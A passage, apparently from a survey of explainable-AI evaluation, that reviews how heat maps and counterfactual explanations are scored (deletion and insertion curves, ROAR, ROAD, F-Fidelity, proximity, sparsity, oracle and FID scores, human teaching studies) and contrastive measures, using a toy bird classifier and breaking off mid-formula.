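An evaluator who removes a pixel has to replace it, usually with black, grey or a blur. The resulting image is unlike those the network was trained on, so the network's score may fall because the image is unusual and not because evidence is missing. The replacement can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore used blur for insertion, which gave every method a higher score. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

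Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels evidently held most of the information needed, so most of the first network's drop came from the unfamiliar input.

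Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), includes this second step. The evaluator computes a heat map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked highest, and trains a network from scratch on the damaged images. The better the explanation method, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 estimators on three collections of photographs, which required 540 modified datasets, and repeated each training run five times.

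They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order, with the useless ones at the top, and removed them from the top down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while they were removing only useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all the useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

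On photographs, three widely used gradient-based methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two techniques clearly beat chance, and both combine maps from several noisy copies of an image. A third technique of this type did worse than a single map.

Retraining creates its own problem because the network being tested is no longer the one that made the decision. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on a spoonbill's bill, and a map correctly marks it. If the bill is removed from all the training pictures, a new classifier can learn to use the neck instead and be just as accurate, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than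 how well it finds those of one particular model.

### Repairs and how they fared

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose a network must say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the evaluator blanks out that side. The retrained network then learns the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

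The effect was large on real data. Rong and colleagues trained a network on nothing but the masks, with no picture behind them, and it named the right one of ten classes in almost 80% of cases, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They describe the problem with mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. With x′ for the damaged image, C for the class and M for the mask,

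I(x′;C) = I(C;x′ | M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M | x′).

The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third offsets it to the extent that the mask can't be inferred from the damaged image. If the holes are a uniform grey, the mask can be inferred exactly, so the third term is zero and the whole second term distorts the result.

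The fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with grey filling and 0.61 with ROAD. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

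*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with holes in them, so that it learns to classify images with missing parts. The holes are placed at random so that they give no information about the class. During the test, the method removes only a random part of what the explanation marks, and never a larger share of the image than was removed in fine-tuning. It uses the same copy to test all the explanation methods.

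Testing a metric requires explanations of known quality. Zheng and colleagues created these by adding noise to a heat map at six levels, from none to 100%. A good metric should rank the six versions by how much noise they contain. The table gives rank correlations for noisy Grad-CAM maps on two image collections when the metric removes the most relevant pixels first. A perfect metric would score −1, while a score of +1 means the metric ranked the maps in exactly the wrong order.

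| Metric | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Partial random removal, no fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in both columns, though it was not perfect on CIFAR-100. ROAR, which was meant to fix plain removal, did worse than plain removal in both. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, all four metrics recovered the right order. The experiment's design assumes that the original map is good and that noise makes it worse, which is plausible for most maps but not guaranteed for a poor one. F-Fidelity also still scores a fine-tuned copy of the network rather than the original.

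The most damaging result for ROAR and ROAD comes from *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version 2026), which tested the effect of blurring the heat maps before scoring them. Blurring a map uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add any information about how the network decides. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Another simple smoothing filter did nearly as well. Results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

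The reason seems to be that compact holes destroy more of the information in an image than scattered ones. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without using the network to choose which half. The retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation, although neither choice contains anything about the model. The random baseline of Hooker and colleagues therefore also seems lenient, because it used scattered pixels.

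Song and colleagues also prove, with a small example, that the problem is one of principle. Suppose an image consists of two independent random bits, the label equals the first bit, and a map always marks the first bit, whatever the model does. Removing that bit destroys all information about the label, so the map gets the best possible ROAR score even though it contains no information about any model.

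Newer papers try other ways of filling the deleted region. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes noise separately for each image, to keep the result as close as possible to the network's training data. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), which studies systems that flag unusual events in video, regenerates the input without the content in question and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of items at random. This control takes little compute, and it partly answers the objection that deletion produces strange inputs, since random deletion produces them too. It would not detect the preference for compact holes unless the random deletions had the same shape.

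A realistic filling also does not ensure that the network processes the altered image in the usual way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) searched directly for maps with the best possible insertion curves, then examined the network's internal computation behind the high scores. It reports that even all-black inputs can produce high confidence. A high insertion score therefore shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce the label in that particular series of images, but the network may be using a different computation from the one it used on the original.

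### The Covid scan

AlRegib and Prabhushankar criticize the existing metrics using a lung scan from the 2021 paper on Causal-CAM. Causal-CAM outscored Grad-CAM on this scan, although both missed the circled region of disease. There is little evidence for those scores, because the deletion and insertion curves in the 2021 paper are averages over the whole test set. For the scan itself, the paper reports that the network classified both masked versions correctly and was more confident in the Causal-CAM version, which kept an area at the bottom right. For a second scan, the two maps kept different areas and the network was equally confident in both.

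If the network had learned the wrong features, the metrics correctly gave a better score to a map that marked those features. Evidence from other networks of the same period makes it plausible that the network had learned them. *SODA* (2020) applied Grad-CAM to seven chest X-rays of Covid patients with the diseased areas marked, and found that two standard networks could focus on dark corners and edges. This support is limited because *SODA* also infers what the networks used from heat maps.

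Alternatively, the network may have used the diseased region and both maps may have been wrong. Deletion and insertion compare maps, so one can score better than the other even if both are wrong. An evaluator could check whether the network used the circled region by blanking it out, a test neither paper reports. A large drop in the network's score would suggest that the maps had missed something the network needed.

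The masking itself is a third possible cause. A scan that is black except for one corner resembles nothing in the training data, but a network with two classes still has to classify it as positive or negative. Its confidence may come as much from the black area as from the corner. Researchers can't tell how much each contributes without retraining or fine-tuning the network, or comparing the result with that of a random mask of the same size and shape.

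Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an unexpected heat map can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Finding out requires evidence about the model that doesn't come from a heat map. For example, *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) trained a network on chest X-rays shrunk to 36 by 36 pixels, which removes much of the spatial detail that a diagnosis would need. A network that still does well on such images is probably relying on something other than the disease.

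The scan is therefore weak evidence against deletion and insertion as measures of faithfulness. AlRegib and Prabhushankar wanted the scores to include a penalty for ignoring the region a doctor would look at, which a localisation score provides. A developer of a medical system needs both kinds of score, because a map that is faithful to a bad classifier would reveal the classifier's fault.

### One class and no alternative

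Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping track the score of a single class, P. Masked accuracy and ROAR measure whether the network still predicts the right label, and a localisation score compares the explanation map for one class with a bounding box for that class. The evaluator doesn't name an alternative class, Q, in any of these tests, but some researchers have adapted them to include one. *GANMEX*, for example, ran ROAR on pairs of classes.

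Other classes affect the result when the evaluator measures a probability, as Petsiuk and colleagues do. In the bird classifier, removing the body first takes the spoonbill's probability from 0.926 to 0.604, 0.331 and then 0.122, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.486. Removing the bill and then the neck first takes it from 0.926 to 0.690, 0.254 and then 0.122, with an area of 0.489. The two rankings score almost the same, whereas on the logit the body-first ranking was clearly better, at 1.83 against 3.17. Removing the bill and the neck lowers the spoonbill's logit by only 2, but it also raises the flamingo's by 2, which makes the flamingo the most probable class at 0.69. Removing the body and the bill instead makes the fox the most probable, at 0.55. The deletion curve shows the fall in the spoonbill's probability in both cases, but not which animal's probability rose.

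## Scoring counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, unlike a deletion curve, includes both the change to the input and the new output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that the bank would have made the loan at £45,000. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time without knowing how the model works. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim by entering the higher income. Evaluating the explanation is harder because many other changes would also have secured the loan, and some are much more useful than others.

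### The nearest input with the wanted output

Whereas training adjusts a model's weights, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. For an original input x and a wanted output y′, they look for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output y′, and the second is the distance from the original. λ weights the first term. The program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

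This makes validity nearly automatic, so checking it afterwards mostly confirms that the program finished. But searches sometimes fail. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, a search guided by typical examples of each class found valid changes for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a data set on obesity and 25 of 60 heart patients. An evaluator who scores only the successes could prefer a method that solves only the easy cases. *CEL* therefore reports both validity and coverage, which is usually the share of inputs for which a method finds an answer.

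Which valid counterfactual the search returns depends heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the data record only as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They then searched for changes to each of five students' data that would have produced an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in them added little to the distance.

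Their solution was to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_i − x′_i| / MAD_i, summing over all features.

The student with the 2.7 average now keeps it and needs an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. For both Black students, the answer included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that an answer without race would not show that the prediction was independent of race. For example, the answers for the three white students did not change race, though they came from the same network.

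### Eight measures of a good counterfactual

The measures below apply to tabular data, such as loan applications. In the formulas, c is the requested class, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Validity is the average of 1[f(x′) = c] over all the inputs a method tried, so every change that gets the right label counts equally. For models that output probabilities, *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) instead uses 1 − p(c | x′), where lower is better, so changes score better when the model is more confident in the new class.

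Proximity is Σ |x_i − x′_i|, often with the MAD weights, and sparsity is the number of changed features, Σ 1[x_i ≠ x′_i]. Lower values are better for both. Small changes spread over twenty features can score well on proximity but poorly on sparsity. A single change of any size scores well on sparsity, because it is easy to communicate.

Closeness to the training data is the average distance from x′ to its k nearest neighbours among the training examples x_(1), …, x_(k):

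(1/k) Σ |x′ − x_(j)|, summing over the k neighbours.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses five neighbours, while Sokol and colleagues use only the nearest. A counterfactual scores well on this measure if it resembles existing cases. The score does not depend on the neighbours' classes, so a realistic case on the border between two classes can score well.

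The trust score takes the classes into account by computing d_other / d_pred, where d_pred is the average distance from x′ to the nearest training examples of its predicted class, and d_other is the same quantity for the closest other class. A ratio well above 1 means that x′ lies among examples of its new class, so counterfactuals that clearly belong to their new class score higher.

The oracle score uses a second, separately trained model called the oracle. If p1 and p2 are the two models' probabilities, the score is p1(c | x′) × p2(c | x′), which is high only when both models give class c a high probability for the counterfactual x′. In the study of user perception, the explained model was a set of boosted decision trees and the oracle was a random forest, another kind of tree-based model.

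Diversity has two meanings. For a set of counterfactuals, it is usually the average distance between them, and a good set offers several different routes to the result. Wachter and colleagues wanted such sets because the nearest change may involve something the person can't alter, and they obtained them by starting the search from different random points. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* instead computes diversity within a single counterfactual, as the average of

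1 − NMI(i, j)

over all pairs of changed features. NMI, or normalised mutual information, is 0 if two features are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. An applicant who would have to change both job and postcode gets a high score on this version but still has only one option.

Actionability means that the person could carry out the change. No formula can derive this from the data alone, because somebody has to list which features can change and in which direction. Sokol and colleagues describe a common workaround of setting the distance to infinity when a counterfactual alters a fixed feature. This is awkward for a feature like age, which can go from 30 to 40 but not from 40 to 30, because a proper distance has to be the same in both directions. The study of user perception left actionability out of its seven measures and noted that current metrics don't capture it.

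### The counterfactuals of the bird classifier

The made-up bird classifier is small enough to try every removal.

| Parts removed | Spoonbill logit | Flamingo logit | Fox logit | Prediction | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | spoonbill | 1 |
| Bill | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | spoonbill | 1 |
| Neck | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | spoonbill | 1 |
| Bill and neck | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | flamingo | 2 |
| Body and bill | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | fox | 2 |
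| Body and neck | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | fox | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | fox | 3 |

Removing any one part doesn't change the prediction, but removing any two does. All three pairs have a sparsity and proximity of 2, so these measures can't distinguish between them if any new label is acceptable. If the requested label is flamingo, only removing the bill and neck is valid.

Published formulas for target-class validity differ in whether they count only changes to the intended class. The formula that Hvilshøj and colleagues print counts every change of label, so a fox would count as a success for someone who wanted a flamingo. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of images that reach the target class and the share that stay in the original class, and the rest have changed to some other class. For one of the image classifiers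 in that study, 45% of the changed images reached the target and almost none kept the original label, so about 55% ended up in another class. Hvilshøj and colleagues' printed formula would have given that method a score of nearly 100%.

Completeness, another measure from the study of user perception, starts with the features that matter most to the original prediction according to SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. The score is the share of their total importance that belongs to features the counterfactual changed. Relative to a picture with no parts, the importances for the spoonbill's logit are 3 for the body and 1 each for the bill and neck. Removing the bill and neck, the only correct way to get a flamingo, therefore scores 2/5, or 0.4, while removing the body and bill, one way to get a fox, scores 0.8. The fox counterfactual scores higher because completeness measures agreement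 with the answer to "Why spoonbill?", in which the body has the most importance even though it supports the flamingo just as much.

### Near or typical

The measures also conflict when everyone agrees on the target. Suppose someone asks for a counterfactual that the bird classifier would label a fox, and the classifier's training pictures show three animals: spoonbills, in which it detects a bill, neck and body; flamingos, in which it detects only the body because its bill and neck detectors respond only to a spoonbill's; and foxes, in which it detects none of these parts.

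The smallest change removes the body and the bill, leaving only a neck. The result is at distance 2 from the original, but it resembles nothing in the training data and is 1 away from the nearest fox. Removing the neck as well increases the distance to 3 but gives an exact match for the training foxes. The model's probability for fox is about 0.55 in both cases. The neck alone therefore scores better on proximity and sparsity, while the typical fox scores better on closeness to the training data and the trust score. A loan applicant may want the smallest change that works, whereas a developer checking what the model has learned about a class may prefer a typical member.

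No accepted rule settles such conflicts. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) states that no global metric exists and that its five measures together give a subjective picture. Stefanowski's *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) likewise finds no clear guidelines beyond checking validity. It also notes that even very similar methods can return quite different counterfactuals for the same case.

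Stefanowski proposes postponing the choice. Several methods each generate counterfactuals, and a program discards any candidate if another is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. If there are only a few, the user can look at them all. Otherwise, the program constructs a hypothetical ideal with the best value on every criterion and picks the candidate closest to it. In experiments on several data sets, the counterfactuals selected this way were competitive with those from the best single methods.

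For the fox, the Pareto front on proximity and closeness contains the detached neck, the detached bill and the typical fox. The ideal candidate would have a distance of 2 from the original and 0 from the training data. Each of the three misses it by 1, so they tie. Someone has to decide how much extra change to accept for one more unit of realism, and the data don't determine that amount. The front is still useful for removing candidates that are worse on every measure, provided the measures make sense.

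### Uncertainty in place of distance

Sokol and colleagues try to replace many of these measures with a more fundamental one, the model's uncertainty. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes and which more data would not reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data that leaves several models equally plausible.

To tell them apart, they train a group of networks and compare the predictions. With H for entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction between two classes and 0 for a certain one,

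- total uncertainty = H(average prediction)
- aleatoric uncertainty = average of H(each network's prediction)
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

If two networks both give spoonbill and flamingo 50% each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives spoonbill 100% and the other gives flamingo 100%, the total is still 1 bit because the average prediction is 50–50, but all of it is epistemic. This disagreement suggests that the input is unlike the networks' training images and their predictions are unreliable, as might happen with an image of a detached neck.

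In this scheme, low epistemic uncertainty is a proxy for closeness to the training data, and low aleatoric uncertainty means that the new input clearly belongs to one class. Sokol and colleagues built one search that used only uncertainty and another that also used distance, and compared both with four existing methods on nine data sets. The uncertainty-only search did better overall on validity and on discriminativeness, a measure of how well the counterfactual separates the two classes. It did poorly on similarity to the original, sparsity and stability (giving similar answers for similar inputs). Adding distance markedly improved similarity and stability but somewhat reduced validity and discriminativeness.

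Uncertainty thus replaced only some of the measures. It can indicate whether a changed loan application is plausible, but not how much the applicant would have to change. The uncertainty-only search also scored badly on plausibility, which it should have handled best. Sokol and colleagues attribute this to the plausibility metric, which is itself a distance to the training data. They may be right, but their experiment includes no independent measure of plausibility to confirm this.

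### Scoring a method on what it optimises

If an evaluator scores a method with the same distance that the method minimised, the score will not reveal that the distance was a bad choice. For the law student with a grade average of 2.7, minimising squared distance produced a counterfactual with an impossible average of 8.4. By that distance, this counterfactual is about 38 away from the original, while the sensible one, a better exam score, is about 276 away. The impossible counterfactual would therefore score as about seven times closer.

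Conversely, Sokol and colleagues point out that a method that uses a distance measure tailored to its data will tend to score badly on benchmarks that use a generic one. A low proximity score may then mean only that the method and the benchmark measure the size of a change differently.

According to Stefanowski, many methods include particular criteria in the quantity they minimise, and papers that introduce a method generally show that it beats earlier ones on selected criteria. Tuning a method's settings can also favour it on the chosen metrics, though less strongly. Sokol and colleagues tuned both of their searches and two of the four rivals for the best average on the six metrics they then reported. This gave the tuned methods an advantage over the two untuned rivals that may not carry over to different metrics.

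*CEL* runs 14 methods on 18 data sets under one protocol, because earlier studies differed in their data splits, models and metrics. This makes the scores comparable, but a method that optimises the density of the training data around its counterfactuals will still have an advantage on density-based scores. Avoiding this circularity requires a test the method did not optimise for, such as a second model, data with a known answer, or people who use the explanations for a task. Researchers have tried all three on images.

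### Adversarial changes to images

For a photograph, the nearest valid change is usually worthless as an explanation, because neural networks can change their prediction in response to noise too faint for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest such change, known as an adversarial example, "a counterfactual by a different name", because both are found by the same search. It has perfect validity and excellent proximity, but a viewer sees no difference between the two pictures and so learns nothing about spoonbills or flamingos. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as proximity.

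Väth and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial changes by what the altered picture shows. Given a picture of a spoonbill, an adversarial change fools the classifier but leaves the bird a spoonbill, while a proper counterfactual turns it into a realistic flamingo. Applying this definition requires judging what each picture shows. People can't do this for thousands of images, so researchers use automatic substitutes.

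Hvilshøj and colleagues tested several substitutes on three methods. The first was a gradient search like that of Wachter and colleagues, which makes tiny changes. The second guides the search with typical examples of the target class. The third, which they had developed, generates new images and makes larger, more visible changes. The table gives results for photographs of faces, where the aim was to change the makeup label.

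| Method | Valid | Distance | IM1 | FID | Oracle agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 96% | 147 | 0.98 | 206 | 83% |
| Guided by examples | 81% | 344 | 0.99 | 484 | 33% |
| Image generator | 99% | 684 | 1.03 | 98 | 90% |

The gradient search scores best on distance because its changes are the smallest. IM1, which is supposed to measure realism, uses two networks that compress and rebuild images, one trained on the target class and one on the original class. It divides the target-class network's rebuilding error by the original-class network's. Lower is better, and the three methods score almost the same. On a related score, IM2, an almost black image did better than a legible digit 8, presumably because an empty image is easy to rebuild.

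FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is the usual measure of realism for generated images. It passes two sets of images through a network and compares the means and covariances of the resulting features, and lower scores are better. On the faces, the image generator scored best, which matches what people see. On handwritten digits, the gradient search scored 25 and the generator 38, so barely visible noise counted as more realistic than legible new digits. The evaluator compares the changed images with the originals, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score of zero. A generator that ignored its input and always produced realistic pictures could also score well.

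The oracle score handles tiny changes better, because noise designed to change one network's prediction often doesn't change another's. On the digits, a second classifier agreed with the first on 92% of the generator's images and 48% of the gradient search's. But the 48% rose to 73% for the same images when Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values and trained new networks. On the faces, the gradient search reached 83%, not far below the generator, but two classifiers with only two labels to choose from will often agree by chance.

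The comparison is also a weak test of which method is better, because the image generator doubles as the classifier it explains, while the other two methods explain a different network. Hvilshøj and colleagues say they meant to compare metrics rather than methods, and the disagreements in the table are informative for that purpose.

Their cleanest test uses handwritten digits with random labels, and dots in the top left corner of each image mark its label. The digit carries no information about the label, so a good counterfactual should change the dots and leave the digit alone. To check this, they introduced the label variation score. It uses a separate classifier for each property of the image and measures how much each classifier's prediction shifts between the original image and the counterfactual. The generator changed the dots but not the digits, while the other two methods also altered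 the digits. On faces, the same score can show whether adding makeup also changes a person's smile.

### Counting changes in meaning

Recent work increasingly counts changes in recognisable properties instead of pixels. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) reports how many of 40 facial attributes differ between the original and the changed picture. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) measures sparsity in the same kind of attribute space and adds a non-adversarial rate, the share of successful changes that also work on an independently trained classifier. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) still reports older measures, such as FID and visual similarity, but also uses AI models that process both images and text, instead of people, to judge the results.

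*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) applies the idea behind the trust score to images. Its semantic margin compares a changed picture with training pictures, using features from a network that resists adversarial noise. The margin is positive if the picture is on average closer to the target class than to the others. If invisible noise makes the classifier being explained label a spoonbill as a flamingo, the picture's features should still be close to those of other spoonbills, and its margin should be zero or less.

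Measures that rely on a second classifier miss adversarial patterns that fool both classifiers. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern passes the non-adversarial test, and if it also affects the oracle, it can score well on diversity and sparsity. Gain is the paper's only measure that avoids this problem, because it depends on what a student learns from the explanations, and the student learns nothing from a meaningless pattern.

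The oracle score can also reject a faithful explanation, because it measures whether a change matters to other models too. Suppose a network has learned that a faint watermark means "flamingo". A counterfactual that adds the watermark explains this network perfectly, but it would fail with an oracle trained on other photographs, because the watermark would not change that oracle's prediction. An oracle trained on the same photographs has probably learned the same shortcut and would pass it. The score is a good way to filter out noise, but it does not measure faithfulness to the model under study. Even an adversarial example is faithful in a narrow sense, since it shows that the network is fragile.

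### Teaching people to tell birds apart

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn from counterfactuals. To explain why a network chose one bird species over another, the method takes a picture of each. The network's last convolutional layer divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid. The method tries all 2,401 ways of replacing one cell of the first picture with one from the second, keeps the swap that most raises the second species' probability, and repeats until the prediction changes. This took an average of 7.4 swaps when the second species was random and 5.3 when it was similar to the first.

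The swaps take place inside the network. The composite photographs that Goyal and colleagues print only illustrate these swaps, and the network might not give the new label to the composites themselves. The counterfactual is therefore valid for an altered internal state, but not necessarily for any picture.

The highlighted regions were checked before people were involved. On artificial images with a single shape in one of nine cells, the method found the right cells every time. On pictures of real birds, 97% of the regions lay on the bird. However, the regions in the two pictures being compared showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one example the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs.

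In the teaching test, 26 graduate students in machine learning learned to distinguish pairs of species. Each session had nine training pictures and five test pictures. When students made a mistake in training, one group learned only that the answer was wrong, another saw a Grad-CAM map and a third saw the counterfactual regions. Students saw no explanations during the test. Average accuracy was 71.09% for the group trained without explanations, 74.29% for the Grad-CAM group and 78.77% for the counterfactual group.

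These differences are weak evidence. Goyal and colleagues report a confidence level of 87% for the advantage over no explanation but only 51% for that over Grad-CAM, and they call for further study of the second comparison. A smaller group of nine people with no machine learning background improved from 61.7% to 72.4% with counterfactuals.

Wang and Vasconcelos used a stricter design for their experiment with warblers. They showed learners only the highlighted regions, so that nobody could learn from the rest of the picture, and tested the learners beforehand to see whether they already knew the birds. They also chose two species that people can't tell apart by colour alone. But a test on one pair of species gives little evidence of how a method performs in general.

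Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, extended the test to 155 pairs, with 25 paid participants. They hid the species' names, since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" gives the answer away. Their own method adds a preference for swapping matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. With randomly chosen pictures, participants who learned from it classified 80.5% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 76.7% for Goyal and colleagues' method and 77.4% for Wang and Vasconcelos's. The researchers also deliberately selected pictures on which their method matched parts better than the others. With these, participants scored 82.1% using their method, 64.3% using Goyal's and 62.8% using Wang and Vasconcelos's. This second comparison suggests that matching parts helps people learn, but the method's advantage was much smaller on the randomly chosen pictures.

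Preferring swaps between matching parts can also increase the number of changes needed. When Vandenhende and colleagues added only this preference to the older method, the share of swaps between matching parts rose from 8.3% to 22.0%, but the number of swaps needed rose from 5.5 to 6.8. When they also let the method choose from several pictures of the second species, the share rose to 35.3% and the number of swaps fell to 3.9.

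A separate network decides which parts match. Vandenhende and colleagues argue that the explanation remains faithful because the classifier alone determines whether the label changes. This protects validity, but the separate network still influences which of the many valid changes people see. The teaching test can't detect this influence because it measures how well people learn to tell two species apart, not how well they understand the network. For the network that recognises albatrosses by the sea behind them, a faithful counterfactual would swap the sea and teach people little about the birds. A good teaching score is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on features that distinguish the birds. The test does avoid scoring methods on what they were optimised for, since none of them searched for explanations that raise people's test results, and it doesn't reward adversarial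 noise. It measures how well people learn from a counterfactual, which is separate from whether they rate it as good.

### Heat maps without a changed input

None of these tests applies directly to Counterfactual-CAM, the heat map made from negated gradients, because it doesn't include an altered picture. One way to score it is to create that picture from the map.

An evaluator could test Selvaraju and colleagues' claim about these maps by removing the marked pixels and checking that the probability of the class under study rises, rather than falls as in ordinary deletion. The bird classifier's map for "spoonbill" is blank, so there is nothing to remove. Its map for "flamingo" marks the bill and the neck. Removing them raises the flamingo's probability from 0.046 to 0.69 and changes the prediction, so this heat map contains a valid counterfactual, and the evaluator can then measure its sparsity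 and proximity. With a real photograph, the evaluator would also have to decide how much of the map to remove and face the same masking problems as in ordinary deletion.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar's stronger claim, that the map shows what the network would have used if the predicted object had been absent, needs a different test. For the picture of the dog and the cat, the evaluator would erase the dog, record the new prediction and then blank out the region the map marks. If the claim is right, removing the marked region should affect the new prediction more than removing a region of the same size elsewhere.

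The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the spoonbill picture also contains a lamp, and the network has a fourth class, "lamp", with a logit of 3 when the lamp is present. The lamp doesn't affect the other logits. The network still predicts "spoonbill", and the negated-gradient map for that class stays blank because the lamp doesn't lower the spoonbill logit. The map is correct on the first reading. But if someone erases the bird, the network predicts "lamp" because of the region the map left unmarked, so the map is wrong on the second reading.

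## Scoring contrastive explanations

An answer to "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" should mark whatever makes the model score spoonbill above flamingo. That depends on both scores, so an evaluator can't check the answer by tracking only one of them. Prabhushankar and colleagues, whose method produces the ornithologist's map, measured neither score. They printed maps that look right, such as one that marks the roof of a car when the contrast is between a convertible and a coupé, and left readers to judge them. Most later metrics measure the gap between two outputs.

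### The gap between two classes

Deletion needs only one change for this purpose. The evaluator still removes features in the map's order, but now records the spoonbill's logit minus the flamingo's. In the bird classifier this gap is

(3b + k + n) − (1 + 3b − k − n) = 2k + 2n − 1,

so the body cancels out. If the body goes first, then the bill and the neck, the gap runs 3, 3, 1, −1, and the area under the curve is about 1.67. If the bill and the neck go first, it runs 3, 1, −1, −1, and the area is 0.33. A good map closes the gap early, so a lower area is better and the bill-and-neck ranking wins. Deletion on the spoonbill's logit alone preferred the body-first ranking.

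Most published metrics use probabilities instead of logits, so classes outside the contrast can affect the score. Removing the body leaves the logit gap at 3, but the difference between the two birds' probabilities falls from 0.88 to 0.57 because the fox's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.37. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for several ways of combining the two outputs, where p is a class's probability. Lower is better for all of them.

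| Quantity tracked | Body first | Bill and neck first |
|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill's logit alone | 1.83 | 3.17 |
| Logit gap | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| p(spoonbill) / (p(spoonbill) + p(flamingo)) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| p(spoonbill) − p(flamingo) | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| p(spoonbill) × (1 − p(flamingo)) | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Every measure that includes the flamingo prefers the bill-and-neck ranking, but the product in the last row separates the two rankings least.

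### The relative probability of the top two classes

The ratio in the third row is the relative probability. It depends only on the logit gap, so the fox can't affect it. Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang used it in 2022 to test a contrastive map that needs no named foil. They take an ordinary map for the predicted class P and subtract a weighted average of the ordinary maps for all the other classes:

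map(P) − Σ α(s) map(s), with α(s) = exp(y(s)) / Σ exp(y(j)), where both sums leave out P.

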